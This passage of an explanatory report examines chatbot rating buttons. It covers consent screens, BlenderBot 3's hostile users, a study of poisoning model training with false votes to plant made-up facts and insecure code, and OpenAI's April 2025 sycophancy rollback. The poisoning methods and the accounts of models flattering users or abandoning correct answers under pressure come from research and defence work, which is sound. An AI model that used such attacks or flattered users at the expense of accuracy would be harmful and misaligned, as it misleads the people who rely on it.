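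To use a thumbs-down as a training label, the developer needs to see the answer and often the earlier messages that explain why it was wrong. But the user has to decide with one click both whether the answer was good and whether the company may have the conversation. A person may be happy to report a wrong answer about a medicine without wanting to share everything they wrote about their illness.

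This also affects which labels the developer gets. People who know the rule may avoid rating private conversations, while people who don't may send more than they intended. The developer could get many ratings on recipes and code but relatively few on health or family problems, where a bad answer may do more harm. None of the three companies' notices gives figures that would show whether this happens.

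OpenAI says that in its Playground, a website where developers test its models, a thumbs-down button appears once the organisation has enabled feedback sharing, and that clicking it gives the user the option to share the conversation. In ChatGPT, by contrast, the thumbs remain after a user opts out of training. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user asked whether others who had opted out still saw the buttons, and another said yes but had to guess from the rules for developers what a click would send.

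A consumer chatbot could let people choose whether to send the conversation with their vote. Frik and colleagues tested a similar option, a switch for withholding the user's ID. Most participants were not very concerned about being identified, and a few doubted that the switch would work. Some wanted eBay to have their ID so that it could follow up. But the switch left the rest of the session in the report, so the test doesn't show how people would react if they could keep a private conversation out.

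### Anthropic's consent screen

Before August 2025, Wheeler reports, Anthropic trained on Claude chats only if users turned on a setting that allowed it. Under the new terms, it could train on new and resumed chats unless users turned the setting off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, and existing users saw that choice in a pop-up window.

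The window had a large black "Accept" button. Below it, a much smaller switch, already on, allowed Anthropic to use the person's chats for training. A faint "Not now" option only postponed the decision. The announcement gives existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose a setting if they want to keep using Claude, but press reports at the time gave the deadline as 28 September.

The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticised this as a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Anyone who pressed the obvious button without studying the window agreed to both the new terms and training. The article argues that the design breaks the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which a pre-ticked box does not count as valid consent.

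The criticism of the design is convincing. The preset switch didn't require users to choose, so Anthropic could not tell people who wanted to help from people who just wanted to close the window. Two equally prominent buttons, one to allow training and one to refuse it, would have shown users' preferences more reliably, though they would probably have given Anthropic fewer conversations to train on.

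The legal claim is less certain, because The Decoder gave its own reading of the law and no regulator had ruled on the screen. The GDPR also lets companies process personal data on grounds other than consent, including a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Wheeler notes that Anthropic's new policy refers to such an interest, and Google relies on the same ground for improving its models. If that ground is valid for training on chats, the rule about ticked boxes may not determine whether the screen was lawful. Showing people what looks like a request for consent would still be misleading.

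Anthropic did at least ask every existing user about training on their conversations. OpenAI had trained on ChatGPT conversations by default from the start, as The Decoder points out, so its users had to look for the setting themselves. Anthropic also lets people change their choice later and excludes deleted conversations from future training.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. For example, a hiring program that ranks women too low may lead an employer to hire fewer of them, and the program could then learn from those decisions that women are weaker candidates.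 The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Article 15 will not normally cover the rating buttons in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The article also requires developers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against people who deliberately try to manipulate the training data.

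## Tay, BlenderBot 3 and deliberately bad feedback

Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving false feedback to change what a model learns. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016, although it isn't clear how much Tay learned from the people who abused it.

Microsoft designed Tay to sound like a friendly young American woman. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Twitter users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft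 Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test on 30 March, and it posted about drugs.

Some of the offensive posts involved no learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that if a user tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay, it would post whatever came next. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay moving from parroting users to writing its own offensive posts. Those posts could have come from the text of the current conversation, from Tay's record of earlier chats with the same person, or from a change to the model that affected everyone. Only the last would mean that users had retrained Tay. In his apology, Lee admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but didn't explain what had gone wrong inside the system. The incident is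 good evidence that people will gang up on a public chatbot, but it does little to show that they can retrain one.

### BlenderBot 3's public demonstration

Meta expected some hostile users when it opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website on 5 August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention Tay when they discuss such users in *BlenderBot 3*. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), could search the internet, and kept notes on what each user told it. Meta wanted users' conversations and ratings for research on how chatbots can learn after release.

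Every message from the bot had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down opened a menu with five reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, looks like spam or advertising, and other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked users to say in their own words what it could have done better. Users could also click on a message to see what the bot had searched for and which passage it had used. This could show them that a bad answer came from a bad search, but the menu had no option for reporting that.

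Before chatting, people had to accept terms that let Meta publish selected conversations for research. They agreed to leave out personal information, and Meta promised to remove identifying details. Conversations were shared by default through a pre-ticked box beside the chat, which users could untick. Claude's later consent screen also had sharing on by default, but the first page of BlenderBot's site had at least described a research project.

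The votes did not change the bot as people used it, because Meta would retrain the model in large batches. Shuster and colleagues explained this in a note on the word "continually" in their paper's title. They also wrote that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new data until researchers had studied its safety, because users might try to teach it falsehoods or abuse.

### Which kind of feedback helped most

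A thumbs-down with a reason is only one way to correct a chatbot. In a companion study, *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared several. They first had 152 people propose 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway. Paid crowdworkers then tried to complete the tasks in more than 14,000 conversations with chatbots, most of which could search the web.

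The crowdworker rated each reply good or bad and, if it was bad, wrote down what was wrong with it. They also picked the step that had failed: the search query, the use of the results, or something else. Then they supplied a better query, marked the right passage or wrote a better answer, and the conversation carried on from the correction.

The table shows how often crowdworkers rated replies as good after the researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on each kind of feedback. Both have about three billion parameters. The main difference is that SeeKeR picks out the relevant information before it writes its reply.

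| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad ratings | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the step that failed, plus good/bad ratings | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to the failed step worked best, and adding ratings helped further. This makes sense because a corrected search query shows where the model went wrong more directly than a rewritten answer does.

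Although the ratings were simple, they alone produced a third of the largest improvement for BlenderBot 2 and nearly two thirds for SeeKeR. These gains depended on DIRECTOR, a method that trains a model to predict, word by word, whether an answer is heading for a good rating, and steers the wording accordingly. Having the chatbot write several answers and choosing the one with the best predicted rating helped less (36.1% and 53.7%).

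These crowdworkers were paid to fill in forms. Xu, Ung and colleagues warn that the public might leave if a chatbot asked them for this much detail. The BlenderBot 3 site collected votes, reasons and comments, but not the corrections that had worked best.

### How many users were hostile

By 17 November 2022, users had agreed to share 227,637 conversations from the site. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, called a conversation adversarial if the site's safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they describe as "relatively arbitrary". By this measure, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial, and these contained 29% of the messages that people sent. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 30% of participants, but its detailed counts are of conversations and messages, and one person could account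 for many of either.

The adversarial group includes people who insulted the bot and people who were testing its limits. Neither group necessarily voted dishonestly. To find out, the researchers had three crowdworkers judge each of a sample of the bot's messages and took the majority view:

| Users' feedback on the message | Crowdworkers called it good: standard conversations | Crowdworkers called it good: adversarial conversations |
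|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Thumbs-downs were about as trustworthy in adversarial conversations as in standard ones. Xu, Ju and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback there was genuine, even when the conversation was toxic. A developer who threw out every vote from a rude user would therefore lose a lot of genuine feedback, including reports of how the bot behaves when provoked.

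The table also shows that a thumbs-up gave the researchers little information. Most of the bot's messages were good anyway, so a thumbs-up raised the chance that a message was good by only seven percentage points in standard conversations and four in adversarial ones. A thumbs-down for any of the three reasons in the table lowered that chance by at least 26 points, though one marked "other" lowered it by only 11 to 14.

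Crowdworkers still disagreed with users about nearly half of all thumbs-downs, if each reason is weighted by how often users chose it. Shuster and colleagues had reported much higher agreement, 79%, for an early sample from a smaller version of the bot. But they had counted a message as bad if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which makes agreement with a thumbs-down more likely. The apparent share of unreliable users therefore depends partly on how the developer combines the checkers' opinions, and the checkers may sometimes be wrong themselves.

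### Discounting hostile users

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests ways to filter out bad labels automatically. The filters first split the training data into parts. For each part, a model trained on all the others predicts the labels. The filter then compares these predictions with the labels users gave, and treats a label as suspicious if the model gives it a low probability.

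A filter can delete each suspicious label, or delete everything from a user who has too many of them. It can also do both, dropping the worst users and then the remaining suspicious labels. A gentler method scores each label partly on the user's record:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average probability it assigns to the user's other labels, and α sets how much the label itself counts. Suppose two users each give a label with a probability of 40%. The first user's other labels average 90%, and the second user's average 20%. With α at 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.30. A filter that removes everything below 0.5 would keep the first label and drop the second.

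Ju and colleagues tried these filters on a task where users label messages as safe or unsafe. The messages came from an existing dataset with correct labels, and the researchers simulated the hostile users, who made up half of all users. Each training set had only about 200 messages. The table gives the resulting models' error rates with no hostile users and with three kinds of them:

| Filter | No hostile users | Users who give wrong labels 80% of the time | Users who mark everything safe | Users who send only subtly unsafe messages and mark them safe |
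|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Delete suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Delete suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Delete both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Score labels partly on the user's record | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Deleting both suspicious users and suspicious labels worked best in the middle two columns. Deleting whole users was too crude on its own, because even hostile users gave some correct labels.

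The last column is worrying because these filters made the model worse than no filter at all. Another method the researchers tried only matched ordinary training. The filters rely on honest users having labelled similar messages correctly, and here nobody had. The model learned the false labels, so they did not stand out as errors. When the filter deleted individual labels, only 29% of them came from the hostile users' bad examples, so it mostly removed good data.

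Like Arena's filter for unusual voters, these filters can exclude honest people, such as a nurse who keeps rejecting a popular but outdated piece of medical advice. When everyone in this experiment was honest, filtering raised the error rate by only two points at most, but the experiment's honest users never disagreed with one another.

Ju and colleagues also tried two methods of finding bad messages among 527 that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. The method that considered a user's other messages did better than the one that judged each message alone, which supports the idea that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. This doesn't show that the method can find false votes, because the test used what people wrote to the bot and not how they rated it.

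### What the votes added to BlenderBot 3x

Xu, Ju and colleagues used the site's data to train an improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. They began with reward models that predicted whether a message was good or bad, and tested them on messages about which three crowdworkers had all agreed:

| Data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 votes from users | 80.7% |
| The same votes, without users who disagreed too often with the model | 82.0% |
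| 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings and the filtered votes | 89.2% |

Filtering out unreliable users raised the score by 1.3 points. Paid ratings did far better with a quarter of the data, and adding the users' filtered votes to them gained only 0.4 points. The test favours paid ratings, because paid crowdworkers also supplied the answers that counted as correct. Even so, users' votes added surprisingly little to a modest number of careful labels.

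The conversations themselves were more useful. In trials with a smaller version of the chatbot, the reward model labelled the bot's past messages as good or bad, and training made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The share of new replies that the reward model labelled good rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, and to 94.5% after a second round. Training directly on users' votes, without a reward model to extend them to unrated messages, reached only 85.1%. Adding other public collections of dialogue gave no improvement, probably because people in them talked about different things.

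A chatbot trained to score well with a reward model will do so, so these percentages can't show whether the replies improved. The researchers also measured how closely replies matched answers written by experts. By that measure, the method with the reward model made replies slightly better, and training directly on votes made them worse. In the final comparison, human judges rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. Training also used paid ratings and public data, so users' votes can't account for all of this difference.

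Training on the reward model's labels improved the smaller chatbot's replies but lowered its safety score in the most hostile test conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then taught it to change the subject when a conversation turned unsafe. With a single stock reply, the chatbot became almost perfectly safe, but the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell to 39.7%, probably because it used the stock reply in harmless conversations too. Varying the reply and penalising its use in safe conversations brought that share back up to 90.4% and kept safety above 99%.

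### What one user's votes could change

BlenderBot's trolls mostly typed abuse and left. A more patient attacker might use the rating buttons to teach a chatbot a particular falsehood. In *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study first posted in July 2025, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether a single ordinary user could do this.

The attacker in their study has the same access as any other user. They can write prompts and vote on the answers, but can't write the model's answers or edit the training data. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to give a false answer some of the time, and casts votes that favour that answer. The developer later trains the model on the votes. The attack succeeds if the model then gives the false answer when somebody else asks about the subject in the normal way.

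Hillel and colleagues ran the main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They simulated all the feedback. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset standing in for ordinary users. They trained with KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes. GPT-5 produced the false statements 43% of the time when prompted, but they did not retrain it.

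They tried to teach the model about an animal that doesn't exist, false financial news, and an insecure way of writing code that switches off a check on a website's identity. They tested it with two-answer questions and with open questions:

| Target | Picks the false or insecure answer from two options | Gives it in reply to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal | 5% before the attack, 65% after | Almost never with the standard training set |
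| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | Almost never with the standard training set |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The 65% figure comes from the stronger of two versions of the attack; the weaker one reached 51%. In all three cases, the model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who ran only that kind of test before release would not notice anything wrong.

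The two columns differ considerably for facts. A model that picks the made-up animal from two options has certainly changed, but people seldom give a chatbot two options. When the researchers asked what the animal was, the model mostly answered as it had before, even when up to 2,000 of its 5,000 training examples were false. The falsehood did appear in 16% of open answers in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them false, but a single user is unlikely to supply half of a developer's feedback.

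The result for code is more serious, because 60% of open answers contained the insecure setting after the standard attack. The 53% adds little, since a model choosing at random between two options would score about 50%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it assert something new. Zephyr's training data presumably included plenty of code with the check switched off, so the votes only had to make the model more likely to produce such code.

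The choice of training method also seems to matter. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the attack had an effect of 11% on the two-answer questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it looks much weaker. The problem therefore isn't unique to KTO, though DPO may be less exposed to it.

The same study reports higher figures from a test that no ordinary user could carry out. The researchers put false answers directly into the training data, each paired with the question they wanted to corrupt. The model then chose the false answer in 97% of two-answer questions and gave it in 93% of open ones, while its general-knowledge score fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. These rates are an upper limit on how far such training can corrupt a model's facts. An attacker who can only use prompts and votes gets a much lower rate on open questions.

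### Do honest votes dilute false ones?

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of false votes mattered much more than their share, so a few hundred could affect even a popular chatbot that gets many honest votes. In their test with the financial news, they kept 100 false examples and added 10,000 ordinary ones, so the false ones made up about 1% of the data. The model still picked the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

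Their explanation is that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to counteract them. An upvote for a good lasagne recipe, for example, does nothing to correct a lie about interest rates. Rankings such as Arena's are different, because every honest vote on a model counts towards the same score that the attacker is trying to change.

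So an attack's effect probably depends on the attacker's share of the votes on the same subject. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 honest votes, five of them about a rare medicine, and an attacker adds 100 false votes about it. The attacker has cast about 1% of all the votes but 95% of those about the medicine. If 900 of the honest votes had been about the medicine, the attacker's share would be 10%. Honest votes might dilute an attack quite well on popular subjects, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test honest votes on the subject under attack.

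The test is also limited because it used two-answer questions, and the same falsehoods hardly ever appeared in open answers. It included only 10,000 honest votes, which is few for a large chatbot, so we can't tell from it what would happen with millions. Hillel and colleagues cite separate research on poisoned training text in which the number of bad examples also mattered more than their share. That makes it risky to rely on the number of honest votes alone for protection.

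### Defences

The simplest defence is to limit how many votes from one person can enter a training run. The standard attack used 200 false examples. If each account could contribute only five, the attacker would need 40 accounts, which is inconvenient but feasible. A limit would do less against a group like the one that targeted Tay in what Microsoft described to eWeek as "a coordinated effort by some users". It would also discard votes from honest people who rate many answers, though a developer could still read those votes to find faults.

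Giving less weight to unreliable users' feedback deals with careless people and with trolls who lie about everything, but it may be much weaker against a targeted attack. An attacker who votes honestly on most subjects would have a good record, and if nobody else asks about the subject being attacked, there are no honest labels to compare with the false ones. That is close to the case in which Ju and colleagues' filters made things worse. Nobody in these studies tested the filters against the attack that Hillel and colleagues describe, so this weakness is a guess, but a developer shouldn't assume that a filter for trolls will stop such an attack.

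Review before training looks more promising for attacks of this kind. Someone looking for clusters of similar conversations should notice a hundred upvotes from one account for the same odd claim. Software can also scan code for known security flaws and reject it regardless of how users voted. Hillel and colleagues used a simple automatic check to spot the insecure setting in their own results. False facts take more work, because reviewers would have to read users' conversations and check whether each claim is true.

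BlenderBot 3x suggests another option, which is to learn from the public's conversations but trust its votes less. A developer could pay raters to judge a sample of real conversations, train a reward model on their judgements, and use that model to score the rest. Given how little the public's votes added to paid ratings, the developer might lose little accuracy this way. It would lose more where only the user can tell whether an answer worked.

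Finally, the developer can test the retrained model before release, as Shuster and colleagues' rule requires. The tests have to cover the subjects people voted on, because a general exam didn't detect any of the changes in the MIT study. The developer could, for example, take questions from the rated conversations, remove any instructions about how to answer, and compare the old and new models' replies.

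It's hard to say how vulnerable today's chatbots are to this attack. Hillel and colleagues reported it to major developers but could not examine the safeguards in commercial systems. Neither their study nor Meta's describes a case in which someone used false votes to plant a fact or a security flaw in a deployed chatbot. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, though, because a successful attack might not change the usual test scores.

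## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs-up ratings and flattery

Honest votes can also change a chatbot for the worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

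OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was a short first explanation, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a fuller one. The second post gives this sequence:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began rolling out the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the rollout, then spent two days watching early usage and users' feedback.
- **Sunday 27 April:** By now it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly.
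- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The model praised users excessively, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI treated this as a safety matter because it could affect users' mental health, make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot or lead them to take risks. It added that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Neither post gives figures for how often the model did these things or whether anyone came to harm.

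### How approval can outweigh accuracy

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

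An invented example shows how this could happen. A user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, each answer's total is:

total = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
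| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once approval has more than a third of the weight. The main signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin, but its weight is now too small to outweigh the flattering answer's lead in approval. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to flatter users in general, not only those with weak business plans.

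The example also suggests how a developer could miss the problem by testing changes one at a time. Suppose two changes each move 20% of the weight to approval. The honest answer still scores 0.08 higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher after both. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and it reported that each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own.

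Those changes also included fresher training data and memory, which lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report the obvious test, retraining the model without the thumbs signal and keeping everything else the same. The ratings are a likely cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from them.

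It also matters who gives the rating. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This conjecture is sensible because someone who wrote a business plan has a reason to want it praised that a hired annotator lacks.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance.

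OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, which reflect much the same approval that the training had rewarded. A larger test would have measured that approval more precisely, but it still wouldn't have shown whether the advice was good.

Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, came closest to catching the problem. Some told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to measured approval from users than to its staff's vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

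Testers and users disagreed about the new model, which was a reason to investigate before launch. Reading a few hundred of the highly rated conversations might have been enough to see what users were approving of. Still, the decision to launch is easy to criticise in hindsight. Testers may often dislike a new model's style for no good reason, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague complaint would release very little.

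### What OpenAI did next

Across the two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and improve its other tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first
- revise how it uses feedback, with heavy weight on long-term satisfaction
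- let users choose between several default personalities
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, much as Microsoft's guidelines recommend.

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't describe the change, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI still used thumbs ratings as a reward signal, or how much weight it gave them.

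OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, reports that the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 0.1 would cut the flattering answer's total at 40% approval from 0.72 to 0.62, below the honest answer's 0.68. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

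These are OpenAI's own figures, and it called the A/B results preliminary. A model trained using a sycophancy score should do well on similar tests, so it may have improved less on kinds of flattery that the score misses. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, wrote that the faster version's sycophancy "still isn't great". OpenAI also kept using users' preferences in training. It trained GPT-5's router, the program that decides which model answers each message, partly on how often users preferred a response.

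Some users missed GPT-4o after GPT-5 replaced it. In the interview *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, the head of ChatGPT called it "a miss" to stop offering GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, and promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. He was surprised by how attached people had become. Their attachment doesn't prove that they wanted flattery, since they may have liked the model's warmth or been used to it. But it shows that a developer can face complaints for removing a model's personality as well as for releasing a bad one.

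OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. This work overlaps with the April problem, since validating a distressed person's fears can be harmful, but the reduction isn't a measure of sycophancy in general.

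An independent test from late 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without instructions about its personality. On three sets of questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, when a neutral model would average about 50%. When a user said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, the model became more positive about it in 95% of the comparisons that weren't tied. They tested the model outside ChatGPT and did not run GPT-4o on the same questions, so their results can't show how much OpenAI has improved.

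### Whether people notice flattery, and whether they prefer it

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how flattery affects people who have quarrelled with someone. In one experiment, 800 people each talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their lives. The researchers set up some of the chatbots to endorse what the person had done and others not to.

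People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, had effects in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended to do, so some may have apologised anyway. But a developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward the chatbot that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

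Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. Each of 200 people discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one version, then rated that version on five-point scales. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the one told to put accuracy first.

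| Version | Correct after pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings. The two sycophantic versions' ratings did not differ measurably from the ordinary version's, even though one of the two gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. Training on ratings like these would do little to stop a model from becoming that sycophantic.

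People were discussing opinions, so they may have had few chances to catch the sycophantic versions in a mistake. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could fix the problem by teaching the model to disagree more warmly. In a further experiment, 198 people each got feedback from one of the four versions on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups, so accuracy under pressure had no detectable benefit on that task.

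Sycophancy did matter when people held mistaken beliefs about a difficult task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 students tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that corrected wrong ideas and on the other with a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably above zero.

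The students gave both chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy, and some blamed their own poor questions for the bad results. But the students rated the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and for how much the program had improved. With 24 students and eight rating questions, some of these results could be due to chance. Still, people can plausibly judge whether a program works better more easily than whether a chatbot is "helpful", so a feedback form could ask about the result.

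Some users notice flattery and test for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Users described giving ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas, asking the same question from another person's point of view and comparing its answers with other chatbots'. Because the researchers searched for posts about flattery, their sample can't show what share of users notice it. They also found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought and valued affirmation. One person's thumbs-up for a comforting answer may be well founded, but training on it could make the model comfort someone else who needs a warning.

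### A writing assistant that helped more and pleased less

Ratings can also count against a tool that helps. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) studied a planning tool at Microsoft Research. It compared users' ratings with the quality of their work, though it did not test sycophancy. In the study, 297 people each wrote two short professional reports with an AI assistant. For the first report, 153 of them used a version that made them set out their message, reader and aim, then choose how to divide up the task, before it wrote a draft. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside a document.

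| First report | Ordinary assistant | Planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 10 | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Could recall the topic three days later | 46% | 65% |

The planning group's reports were better, but people in that group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. An AI judge scored their reports 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale. Human raters, who read only a sample, scored them 0.44 points higher. The human raters saw the original headings and layout, which the researchers had removed for the AI judge, so presentation may partly explain the larger difference. The memory result is less certain because only about half the participants answered the later survey. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance.

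A developer who ran an A/B test on helpfulness ratings would probably have dropped the planning tool. That might be the right decision for some users, since 12 extra minutes is a lot of time to spend for a slightly better report. But the ratings could not reflect a later benefit, because people gave them before writing the second report, which everyone wrote without the tool. On that report, people who had used the tool before wrote clearer instructions for the AI and slightly better reports, in about the same time as everyone else.

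### What people can judge straight away

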